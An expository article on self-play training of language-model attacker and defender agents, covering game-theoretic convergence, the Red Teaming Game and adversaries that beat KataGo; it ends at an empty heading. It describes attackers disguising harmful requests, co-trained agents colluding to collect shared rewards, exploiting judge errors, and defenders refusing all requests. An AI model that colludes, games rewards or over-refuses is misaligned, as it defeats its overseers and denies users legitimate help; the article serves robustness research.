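# Self-play training for language-model agents: when it produces robustness and when it produces collusion

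## What self-play, exploitability and collusion mean

Self-play trains an agent against current or earlier copies of itself, or against other models that learn alongside it. It has long been used in programs for board games. Researchers now also use it on large language models, often to make them harder to misuse. In that setup, one model, the attacker, earns reward for causing a failure, and another, the defender, earns reward for avoiding the failure while still doing its task. Progress on one side should force progress on the other, so the designers would not have to think of every attack themselves. But the defender may learn to resist only the attacker it trained with, to refuse every request, or to settle with the attacker into a pattern that earns both of them reward and defeats the designers' purpose.

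### One round of training

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Self-RedTeam. In simplified form, a round starts with a seed, which is a plain request from a dataset, such as one for a program that deletes government files. The attacker rewrites the seed to make its purpose harder to see. The defender receives only the rewritten request and replies to it. A judge, here a separate classifier model, then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. If the reply was harmful, the attacker gets, say, +1 and the defender −1. If the reply was safe, the attacker gets −1 and the defender +1. The training program then makes one update to how the attacker writes and another to how the defender answers, and the next round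 begins.

Some seeds are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker then has to make a harmless request look suspicious, and the defender loses reward if it refuses.

Co-training means updating two or more agents during the same run, each on the results of their interaction. In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender, so both updates act on the same weights. *MAGIC* (2026) describes training two separate models in turn, freezing the attacker while the defender learns and then the defender while the attacker learns.

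### How the updates work

The updates are a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They adjust a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is already a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. It writes a reply by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. The reward is a number the model receives when the reply is complete.

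A policy-gradient update uses the reward to change the model's weights. The program samples a batch of replies and compares each reply's reward with an expected value, usually close to the average. The difference is the advantage, A. The weights move in the direction A × ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to reply y after prompt x. Replies that did better than expected become more probable, and the rest become less probable. The model gets no explanation of why a reply scored well, so the update strengthens whatever the model did before the reward.

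Without a constraint, this process tends to find one output that gets rewarded and repeat it. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a common form, the penalty for each token is β × log(π / π_ref), where π is the token's probability under the current policy, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the attacker now gives it 0.4. The logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, so if β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.14. Ten such tokens add up to a penalty of about 1.4, which outweighs a reward of 1 for winning.

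Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, measured the effect of loosening the penalty. They trained a model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. Before training, 3.7% of the questions succeeded. At the weakest penalty, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. This narrowing onto one or a few kinds of output is called mode collapse. At the strongest penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

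### Terms from game theory

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors for a fixed stake. In a general-sum game, the total depends on what the players do, so both can gain or lose together. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate several of these ideas with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a general-sum game. Two suspects each choose to confess or to lie. Each serves two years if both lie and seven if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect serves one year and the other serves eight.

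A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both suspects to confess, because a suspect who switches to lying gets eight years in prison instead of seven. Both would get much shorter sentences if they both lied, so an equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for the players.

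Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against a strategy than it would win at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which gives average winnings of zero. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter. The opponent gains an average of 0.25 of the stake per round, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25.

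Nobody can calculate exploitability for a language model, because nobody can list every possible attack and pick the best. Researchers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the failure the attacker sought. This rate depends on the attacker, so a model can have a low rate against a weak attacker and still be highly exploitable. Much of the disagreement over self-play results comes from differences in how strong and how unfamiliar the test attackers were.

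### From board games to language models

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, traces learning by self-play to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Gerald Tesauro's 1995 work applied it to backgammon. The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. In all of these games, fixed rules decide who wins. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) used self-play to train one neural network as both attacker and defender in a mathematical game. This worked because both roles depend on judging which of two sets of pieces has the higher potential. An attacker and a defender in a conversation do not obviously share a skill in this way.

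Self-play for language models grew partly out of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its failures. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained faced a chatbot that never changed, so only one side learned. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) had one model learn both sides of a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a target word and tries to lead the defender into saying it, without saying it first. The defender tries to work out the word and may announce a guess, which wins if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If neither side wins within the turn limit, the game is a draw. A program can judge most of the game by checking for the word, and the rewards are zero-sum. The method, SPAG, was meant to improve reasoning rather than safety. The models first imitated games played by GPT-4, then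 played copies of themselves with target words drawn from the 50,000 most frequent English words. Over three rounds of self-play, each role learned only from the games it had won, because learning from losses had made training unstable. For LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 52.6. A comparison model that had the same imitation stage and then ordinary fine-tuning reached 51.2, so self-play accounts for a little over one point of the gain.

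### Four outcomes of co-training

Designers of a safety game want **robustness against unseen attackers**, which means that the defender resists attackers that had no part in its training while still answering harmless requests. Only testing against an outside opponent can establish this. Liu and colleagues tested their defenders with three existing jailbreaking programs (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). Cheng and colleagues had their models play against GPT-4, and the models' win rate rose with each round of self-play. This second test is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 had also supplied the games the models first learned to imitate.

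**Robustness only against the training partner** can produce the same training curves, with attack success falling round after round. According to *DACE* (2026), the attacker collapses onto a few high-reward attacks, and the defender forgets how to handle the older ones because it no longer sees them. *DACE* measures this forgetting by running attacks from an earlier stage of training against the current defender and averaging the increase in their success rate. Rock-paper-scissors has the same weakness, since a player can beat each new opponent in turn and still lose to the one from two steps back. One countermeasure is to train against a variety of opponents. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training against several defenders diversified the attacks of an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play.

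A **trivial solution** satisfies the reward without doing the task. The standard example is a defender that refuses everything. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the defender receives a reward of −1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any refusal. If the attacker sends only requests on which no answer does better than a refusal, the defender has no reason to stop refusing, and the attacker cannot push the defender's reward below 0. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same game also has an equilibrium in which the defender is safe and as helpful as possible, so the designer cannot tell from convergence alone which of the two training has reached. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to multi-turn conversations.

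The usual remedy is to add harmless requests to the game and reward useful answers to them, as *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does. This removes the incentive to refuse everything. But if the harmless examples are too few or too easy to recognise, the model can still over-refuse, a milder fault in which it turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

**Collusion** is learned joint behaviour that raises or protects both agents' rewards while defeating the designer's purpose in setting them against each other. For example, a designer might reward the attacker for every prompt that the judge labels hostile and the defender for every safe reply. The attacker can then write blatant threats, the defender can refuse them, and both receive full reward in every round. The defender never meets a disguised attack, so it learns nothing about them. A defender that refuses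 everything is different because it needs no help from the attacker, and in a zero-sum game the attacker gains nothing from the refusals.

### Collusion without a plan

Collusion does not require a secret agreement. In the example, the two models exchange only the prompt and the reply, and neither has to represent the other's interests or know that a designer exists. When one model happens to write a blatant prompt and the other refuses it, both earn reward, and the updates make both behaviors more likely next time. After enough rounds, the models do nothing else. A test for collusion therefore has to look at what the two models do and what reward they earn, because searching the transcripts for a hidden message or a stated intention could miss it.

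A strictly zero-sum reward prevents this kind of collusion, because there is no joint gain to share. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) defends its design by arguing that opposite rewards prevent degenerate solutions in which both objectives improve together. This protection holds only to the extent that the rewards are opposite. In Self-RedTeam, the contest is zero-sum, but each role also earns a bonus for keeping to the required output format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the intent of the seed. Both players can collect these bonuses in the same round, so the game as a whole is general-sum. Some other designs, such as the one in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), deliberately give up opposite rewards. A general-sum game makes collusion possible, but experiments are needed to show whether training produces it.

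Role interference can look like collusion from outside, since in both cases the attacker stops putting pressure on the defender, but it happens because the two roles share weights. An update meant for one role also changes the other and can weaken it. La Malfa and colleagues show in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that, for a small step, a defender update changes the attacker's expected reward in proportion to the inner product of the two roles' gradients, a measure of whether their updates point the same way. Both roles improve if they do, but if the updates point in opposite directions, the attacker gets worse as the defender learns. The paper calls the result self-consistency and also uses the phrase "implicit coordination or collusion between roles". This phrase conflates interference, which lowers the attacker's reward, with collusion, in which the attacker is rewarded well.

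Interference and collusion therefore need different remedies. To reduce interference, the same researchers froze the base model and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights, so that training one role could not change the other's weights. Against the same untrained target, their attackers succeeded about 15% more often than Self-RedTeam's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of interference, because adapters also change far fewer weights than the full fine-tuning that Self-RedTeam uses. Separate weights do not stop collusion, because each model still learns from what the other produces, and two models that share no weights can settle into a pattern in which both are rewarded.

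## When self-play converges: a small attack-and-defence game worked by hand

If a game has only two attacks and two defences, we can work out where self-play training should end with a few lines of arithmetic. In this invented game, an attacker tries to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request. The attacker can disguise the request as fiction, such as a scene in a thriller, or as code, such as a function to complete. The defender can screen each request for only one of the two disguises.

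The attacker and defender each choose without seeing the other's choice. An attack fails if the defender screens for the disguise the attacker chose. Otherwise, an attack disguised as fiction succeeds 80% of the time, and one disguised as code succeeds 40% of the time. The attacker earns 1 for a success and the defender loses 1, so the game is zero-sum, and the success rates below are also the attacker's expected rewards.

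| | Defender screens for fiction | Defender screens for code |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker uses fiction** | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Attacker uses code** | 0.4 | 0 |

### The equilibrium

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always screens for one disguise, the attacker does better with the other, and then the defender does better by screening for that one instead. At equilibrium, both players must therefore choose at random, with the right probabilities.

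Let p be the probability that the attacker uses fiction and q the probability that the defender screens for it. Fiction then succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − q) and code with probability 0.4q. If one of these were larger, the attacker would use only that disguise, and the defender would respond by screening only for it. The two must therefore be equal at equilibrium, so 0.8(1 − q) = 0.4q and q = 2/3. The same reasoning gives p. Screening for fiction lets through 0.4(1 − p) of the attacks and screening for code lets through 0.8p, and these are equal when p = 1/3.

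The attacker uses its stronger disguise only a third of the time, because the defender watches for that one twice as often as for the other. Attacks succeed with probability 4/15, or about 0.267, which is the value of the game. No defender can guarantee a lower rate. If attacks succeeded 10% of the time in training, the designer should conclude that the attacker was playing badly.

### Calculating exploitability

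Write u(a, d) for the attacker's expected reward when attack a meets defence d, and V for the value of the game. The exploitability of a defence is then

exploitability(d) = max over a of u(a, d) − V.

In this game the exploitability is max{0.8(1 − q), 0.4q} − 4/15. If the defender always screens for fiction, q = 1 and the attacker's best response is code, which succeeds 40% of the time, so the exploitability is 0.4 − 0.267 = 0.133. If the defender always screens for code, q = 0 and fiction succeeds 80% of the time, so the exploitability is 0.533. Tossing a coin between the two gives 0.133, no better than always screening for fiction, because randomising helps only with the right probabilities.

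The attacker's exploitability is V minus the lowest success rate a defender can hold it to. A defender can hold an attacker that always uses fiction to a rate of 0, so that attacker's exploitability is 0.267. Researchers often call the sum of the two players' exploitabilities NashConv or the duality gap. This sum is zero only at an equilibrium.

A tester who tried only fiction against the defender that always screens for fiction would see every attack fail and miss the 0.133.

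### Why alternating best responses cycle

Suppose the designer trains one player at a time and lets each find its best response before the other resumes. Both start with fiction.

| Step | Player that retrains | New strategy | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Both choose fiction | 0 |
| 1 | Attacker | Uses code | 0.4 |
| 2 | Defender | Screens for code | 0 |
| 3 | Attacker | Uses fiction | 0.8 |
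| 4 | Defender | Screens for fiction | 0 |

Step 4 restores the starting position, so longer training only repeats the loop, even though each player found the best possible reply to its current opponent. Any schedule that freezes one player while the other learns, as MAGIC's does, could fall into such a loop if each phase ran to a full best response. Attack success is zero after every defender phase, but the defender's exploitability is 0.533 after step 2 and 0.133 after step 4. Go programs trained by self-play have likewise lost to adversaries trained specifically to beat them.

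### Fictitious play and the convergence of averages

Self-play can converge if each player responds to the opponent's whole history instead of its latest move. George Brown proposed this rule, called fictitious play, in 1951. In each round, each player counts how often the opponent has made each choice so far and plays the best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

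In the disguise game, the attacker uses fiction whenever the defender has screened for it less than two thirds of the time so far. The defender screens for fiction whenever the attacker has used it more than a third of the time. Suppose the attacker opens with fiction, the defender opens by screening for it, and each repeats its last move when the other's rate exactly equals the threshold. After 100 rounds, the attacker has used fiction 37 times and the defender has screened for it 75 times. A defender that chose at random each round, screening for fiction with 75% probability, would have an exploitability of 0.033.

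The defender's latest move is no better in round 100 than it was at the start. The attacker uses code while the defender screens for fiction, so the current defender still has an exploitability of 0.133. Robinson's theorem applies only to the average of all past strategies. The latest strategy may keep switching forever, in longer and longer runs.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), which applies game-solving methods to training language models on preferences, calls this average-iterate convergence. The average of the first K strategies approaches an equilibrium as K grows, even if the strategies themselves do not. Mirror descent also converges this way in two-player constant-sum games. In its usual form, it multiplies the probability of each choice by a factor that grows with the choice's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

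An average strategy is awkward to use with a language model, because the developer would have to keep every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) and draw one at random for each conversation. Averaging the checkpoints' weights is not a substitute, since the resulting model may not reproduce the checkpoints' average behaviour.

### Cycling when both players learn at once

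A full best response is an abrupt change, and it would be natural to blame the cycle on that. But small, smooth, simultaneous updates cycle as well. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. Each player keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and plays the mixture with the highest total after subtracting a penalty that favours spreading the probability out. With the most common penalty, based on entropy, the disguise game follows two equations:

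dp/dt = p(1 − p)(0.8 − 1.2q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1.2p − 0.4)

The attacker uses fiction more and more often while the defender screens for it less than two thirds of the time. The defender screens for fiction more and more often while the attacker uses it more than a third of the time. Because each player is always adjusting to the other's current strategy, their strategies circle the equilibrium.

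The proof relies on a quantity that stays constant during learning. For the entropy penalty, this quantity is the KL divergence of each player's current mixture from its equilibrium mixture, summed over the two players. If both start at 50–50 in the disguise game, the sum is 0.113 and stays there however long they learn. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares this total distance from equilibrium to the energy of a frictionless mechanical system, which also stays constant.

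The theorem assumes two players, a zero-sum game, an equilibrium that uses every strategy, and continuous time, meaning infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the two players use different penalties. When the equilibrium leaves some strategies out, the players gradually stop using them and play keeps moving among the others. Play is certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

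Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that each player's regret, the average reward it lost by not playing the best single strategy in hindsight, shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the time elapsed. A designer who watched only regret could not tell whether the pair had settled or was still circling.

With steps of finite size, the order of updates matters too. According to *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022), players using plain gradient descent spiral outwards if they step at the same time and cycle if they take turns. Players who take proximal steps, which use the gradient at the point where the step will land, converge.

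### Settling down through regularisation

Magnetic mirror descent supplies the missing friction. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, analysed this update:

π_new = the π that maximises E[Q] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

Here E[Q] is the expected reward against the opponent's current strategy. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet, with strength α. The third term keeps the new policy near the old one, and η sets the step size.

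For zero-sum games given as a table of rewards, the paper proves last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current strategies themselves converge and don't need to be averaged. The proof requires α to be above zero and η to be at most α/L², where L is the largest absolute value in the reward table. Under these conditions, the distance to the solution, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα at every step. In the disguise game L is 0.8, so with α = 0.1 the largest permitted step size η is about 0.156. At that step size, the bound on the distance halves about every 45 steps. Without the pull towards the magnet, the proof fails, and the plain gradient version of the method cycles or diverges.

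The players converge to a quantal response equilibrium rather than the Nash equilibrium, in which each player favours better strategies without dropping worse ones. In the disguise game with α = 0.1 and a magnet that weights both choices equally, the attacker uses fiction about 40% of the time and the defender screens for it about 70% of the time. The defender's exploitability is about 0.013, which is small enough to accept in exchange for stability. A smaller α would reduce it further but make training take longer.

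It seems sensible to weaken α gradually during training, or to move the magnet to the latest policy from time to time. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent to train game-playing agents, states that no convergence result is known for either change.

Language-model training already contains rough counterparts of both terms. The KL penalty towards a frozen reference model acts as the magnet. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step, and *NashDreamer* uses such clipped updates to implement the third term. But the KL penalty varies between kinds of attack. If the reference model hardly ever writes a certain kind, the penalty for it is heavy, and even a converged attacker would use it less than an unpenalised attacker would.

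Sokota and colleagues also tried their method with neural networks, on small hidden-information versions of Hex and noughts and crosses. The method reduced an approximate measure of exploitability in both games. The theorem does not cover those runs, because the networks' weights determine move probabilities only indirectly.

### Population methods

Population methods keep old strategies in use, so a player cannot forget how to counter them. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, starts with one or a few strategies for each player. It solves the game restricted to these strategies, finds each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, adds those responses to the populations, and repeats.

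In the disguise game, suppose the attacker's population contains only fiction and the defender's contains only the screen for fiction. The attacker's best response is code, so code joins its population. In the enlarged game, the attacker should always use code. The defender's best response to that is the screen for code, which joins the defender's population. Both populations are now complete, so solving the game gives the true equilibrium of 1/3 and 2/3. Neither player can improve on it, so the method stops. In any finite zero-sum game, the method eventually stops at an equilibrium, because in the worst case the populations grow to include every strategy.

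Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalised the idea in 2017 as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each member of a population is a trained policy, and reinforcement learning supplies approximate best responses. The approximation weakens the stopping rule. If the attacker never learns the code attack during training, each population stays at one strategy and no known attack gets through. Exploitability measured within the populations is then zero, although the defender's real exploitability is 0.133.

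### Assumptions that language models break

All these results assume that a player sets the probability of each strategy directly, which makes its expected reward a linear function of those probabilities. A language model sets them through billions of shared weights, so raising the probability of one reply changes the probabilities of many others. The convergence proofs do not apply here because the expected reward is no longer a simple function of what training adjusts, which is now the weights.

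Fictitious play and follow-the-regularised-leader also assume that a player knows what every strategy would have earned, but a language model learns only from the replies it sampled. If the attacker never writes a code disguise, no reward can make that disguise more probable. For the same reason, reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find a best response. When an attacker stops improving against a frozen defender, the defender may be sound or the attacker's search may have stalled, and the reward curve looks the same in both cases.

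Rewards from a judge model are less reliable than the payoffs in a table, because the judge makes errors. An attacker that finds an error can earn reward without causing any harm, and the two models are then in effect playing a different game from the one the designer wrote down.

Ordinary learning keeps cycling instead of converging in the disguise game, even though the game has a perfect judge, two strategies per side and exactly opposite rewards. Competition alone is therefore no reason to expect language models to converge in a much larger game.

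### How a shared bonus changes the incentives

The remaining assumption is that the rewards are opposite. Suppose the attacker can choose between a strong attack, which succeeds with probability 0.4 against a fixed defender, and a token attack, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a success, and the defender gets 1 for a failure. These rewards always sum to 1, so the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game. The designer then adds a validity check, perhaps for correct formatting, and gives both players a bonus v whenever the exchange passes. Exchanges pass half the time with a strong attack and every time with a token attack.

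| Expected reward | Strong attack | Token attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | 0.4 + 0.5v | 0.1 + v |
| **Defender** | 0.6 + 0.5v | 0.9 + v |
| **Sum** | 1 + v | 1 + 2v |

The attacker prefers token attacks once 0.1 + v exceeds 0.4 + 0.5v, which happens when v is above 0.6. At v = 0.5, it earns 0.65 from strong attacks and 0.60 from token attacks. At v = 1, it earns 0.9 from strong attacks and 1.1 from token attacks, and switching to token attacks also raises the defender's payoff from 1.1 to 1.9. In the training log, attack success falls from 40% to 10%, as it would if the defender had improved, even though the defender is the same model as before.

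The attacker would make this switch even if it alone received the bonus. If the defender also receives the bonus and its replies also affect whether an exchange passes the check, it gets more reward by helping the exchange pass, even if this makes its replies somewhat less safe. Once the defender can learn, the players can reinforce each other's part in the pattern.

This example suggests a test for any attack-and-defence design, which is whether the sum of the two rewards varies with behaviour the agents control. If the sum is constant, the agents cannot both gain by colluding. If it varies, the designer should find out which behaviour raises it and whether that behaviour is wanted. In this game, the sum rises from 1 + v to 1 + 2v when the attacker stops trying.

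Some variation in the sum of the players' rewards is harmless. A KL penalty changes the sum, but each player's penalty depends only on its own policy, so neither can raise its reward by reducing the other's penalty. If such penalties are the only departure from opposite rewards, each player's best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game. This is why Sokota and colleagues could treat the regularised game as a contest with a single solution. The most worrying terms are those that depend on what both players do. Repetition can also lead to collusion in general-sum games, because a threat of punishment in later rounds can hold both players to a pattern that neither would keep up in a single round.

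A constant sum also does not guarantee that the attacker does its job. If the designer added v to the attacker's reward and subtracted v from the defender's, the sum would stay at 1, but the attacker would still prefer token attacks when v was above 0.6. The reward would be badly chosen, but this would not be collusion, because the defender would lose v whenever the attacker received it.

### The Red Teaming Game

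*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply population methods and exploitability to language models. In its Red Teaming Game, an attacker and a defender, both built from a model with 3 billion parameters, hold a three-round dialogue. The first attack comes from a dataset, and the attacker writes the next two. A separate toxicity model, trained on human safety preferences, scores each exchange above zero if the defender's reply is harmful and below zero if it is safe.

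Their solver, GRTS, is a form of PSRO. It starts with one model on each side. In each iteration, it uses PPO to train a new attacker against defenders drawn from the defender population, then a new defender against attackers drawn from theirs. It then plays the attackers against the defenders to fill in a table of average scores, and solves that table for new mixing probabilities. The attacker earns the toxicity score plus a bonus for attacks unlike those already in the population. The defender receives the negative of the attacker's reward, including the diversity bonus, so the rewards always sum to zero and the design passes the reward-sum test.

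Over 15 iterations, the reported exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. This figure is the sum of what both sides could gain by deviating, measured in units of the toxicity score, which averaged between about −15 and +10 in the paper's tests. It cannot be compared with the 0.133 of the disguise game. Attack success fell from 52% to 1% on the opening prompts and ended at about 10% in the later rounds.

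Ma and colleagues take the fall in exploitability as a sign that the solver had reached an approximate equilibrium. But their definition of exploitability lets each side switch only to a mixture of models already in its population. Each population starts with one model and gains one per iteration, so after 15 iterations it holds about 16. An exploitability of 0.8 means that no mixture of those few attackers could gain much against the defender mixture, but it does not limit what a new attacker could do. The paper's convergence proof does not rule out a stronger new attacker either, because it assumes that responses approach true best responses, which PPO cannot guarantee.

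Matches outside the populations are more informative. A defender trained against a single frozen attacker beat that attacker with an average toxicity of −9.65, but a GRTS attacker raised the average to +7.43. The defender was robust only against the attacker it had trained with. In the reverse test, an attacker trained against a single frozen defender reached only −6.90 against a GRTS defender.

The attackers also transferred to some larger models they had not trained against. Against OpenChat-3.5, with 7 billion parameters, the attacker from the twelfth iteration succeeded in 56% of third-round exchanges, compared with 19% for the attacker trained against a frozen defender. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, which had stronger safety training, the rates were 11% and 4%. The gain did not grow steadily across iterations, as the attacker from the fifth iteration was no better than the comparison attacker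 on several models. The defenders were tested against a much narrower set of outside opponents, so their robustness is less certain.

The outcome also depended on the judge, a toxicity model. When Ma and colleagues trained it on 30,000 examples instead of 300,000, the game became much less stable and both sides' outputs collapsed more severely onto repeated patterns. Even with the judge trained on 300,000 examples, defenders earned high rewards by opening with "As an AI Language Model" and refusing to answer. The researchers tried to filter out refusals with a list of stock phrases, but the defenders found many other ways to refuse.

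## Go programs trained by self-play and the adversaries that beat them

Go offers a harder test of self-play than the Red Teaming Game because fixed rules determine who wins, and because researchers have trained opponents specifically to beat programs that had already been trained. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point beside it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

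### How KataGo learned to play

KataGo, an open-source program that Wu describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its neural network's two main outputs are a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses both to explore likely continuations through Monte Carlo tree search. The amount of search is measured in visits, and more visits let KataGo look further ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so training shifts the policy towards those moves. It also shifts the value estimate towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then plays the next batch of games.

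The main training run lasted 19 days, used at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs) and produced 4.2 million games. A new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won at least 100 of 200 games between them. Wu also added random noise to the policy's suggestions so that the search would sometimes try moves the network rated poorly. The trained program won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Training continued for years afterwards and had used more than 15,000 GPU-days by the time of the first attacks.

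Researchers had good reasons to expect such a program to be robust. Go is zero-sum, so KataGo's training opponent gained from every mistake KataGo made. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) expected self-play to have already removed the easy exploits, and they note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium. Other researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises (in a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C). KataGo can also use search to check a move before playing it. But each new network had to pass a test match only against the previous one, which had learned from much the same games.

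### How the adversary trained

Wang and colleagues froze the network of KataGo, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. Unlike in co-training, KataGo could not adapt. The adversary played by the normal rules, placing stones or passing. It could also run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, but it had no access to the weights. The researchers call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has it.

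The adversary's network started with random weights, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming another strong Go player. It played full games against KataGo but trained only on its own moves, since training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's moves with the program's own network. The adversary's search instead drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network. This left out KataGo's own search, but simulating that search in full would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

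An adversary with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so game results alone would have taught it very little. KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as who will own each point on the board, and the adversary could learn these even from lost games. The researchers started it against weak early versions of KataGo and switched to a later version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary faced the newest network, they increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move.

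### Two exploits

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass early, while some of the adversary's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, those stones stopped the territory from counting, so the adversary won on points. After only 20.4 GPU-days of training, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing too soon, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

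Repeating the training against the protected KataGo produced a very different opponent, the cyclic adversary. This adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

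| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Rule against early passing | Games | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search made the attack less reliable but did not stop it, and at 10 million visits each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the true figures could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. The adversary used 600 visits per move. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

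The adversary transferred only weakly to programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It often mispredicted these opponents because its search still predicted KataGo's moves. People have had much more success with the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned to carry it out without a computer's help by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and could win even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

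### A winner that loses to amateurs

KataGo beats human professionals but loses to the cyclic adversary, which in turn loses to amateurs. When the researchers put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, even novices could defeat it. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, though many people expected non-transitivity to disappear at high levels of skill in Go. The adversary's losses to amateurs also rule out the explanation that it beat KataGo by becoming the better Go player.

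The win rates put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If players take each colour equally often and draws are impossible, perfect play gives each side half the wins. Assuming the adversary played both colours equally often, its 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. The true figure could be higher, because the best response to KataGo might win more often than this adversary does.

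A low win rate is much harder to interpret, since the adversary's training may have stalled. A win rate below 50% gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, since a copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo. It can still be a warning sign if the adversary loses to amateurs, because such a player should win almost no games against a superhuman program. A win rate above 50% also needs checking, since someone could reach it by training an ordinary Go program for longer than KataGo. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report the adversary's training compute and check that weaker players can beat it.

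### Three defences and their new adversaries

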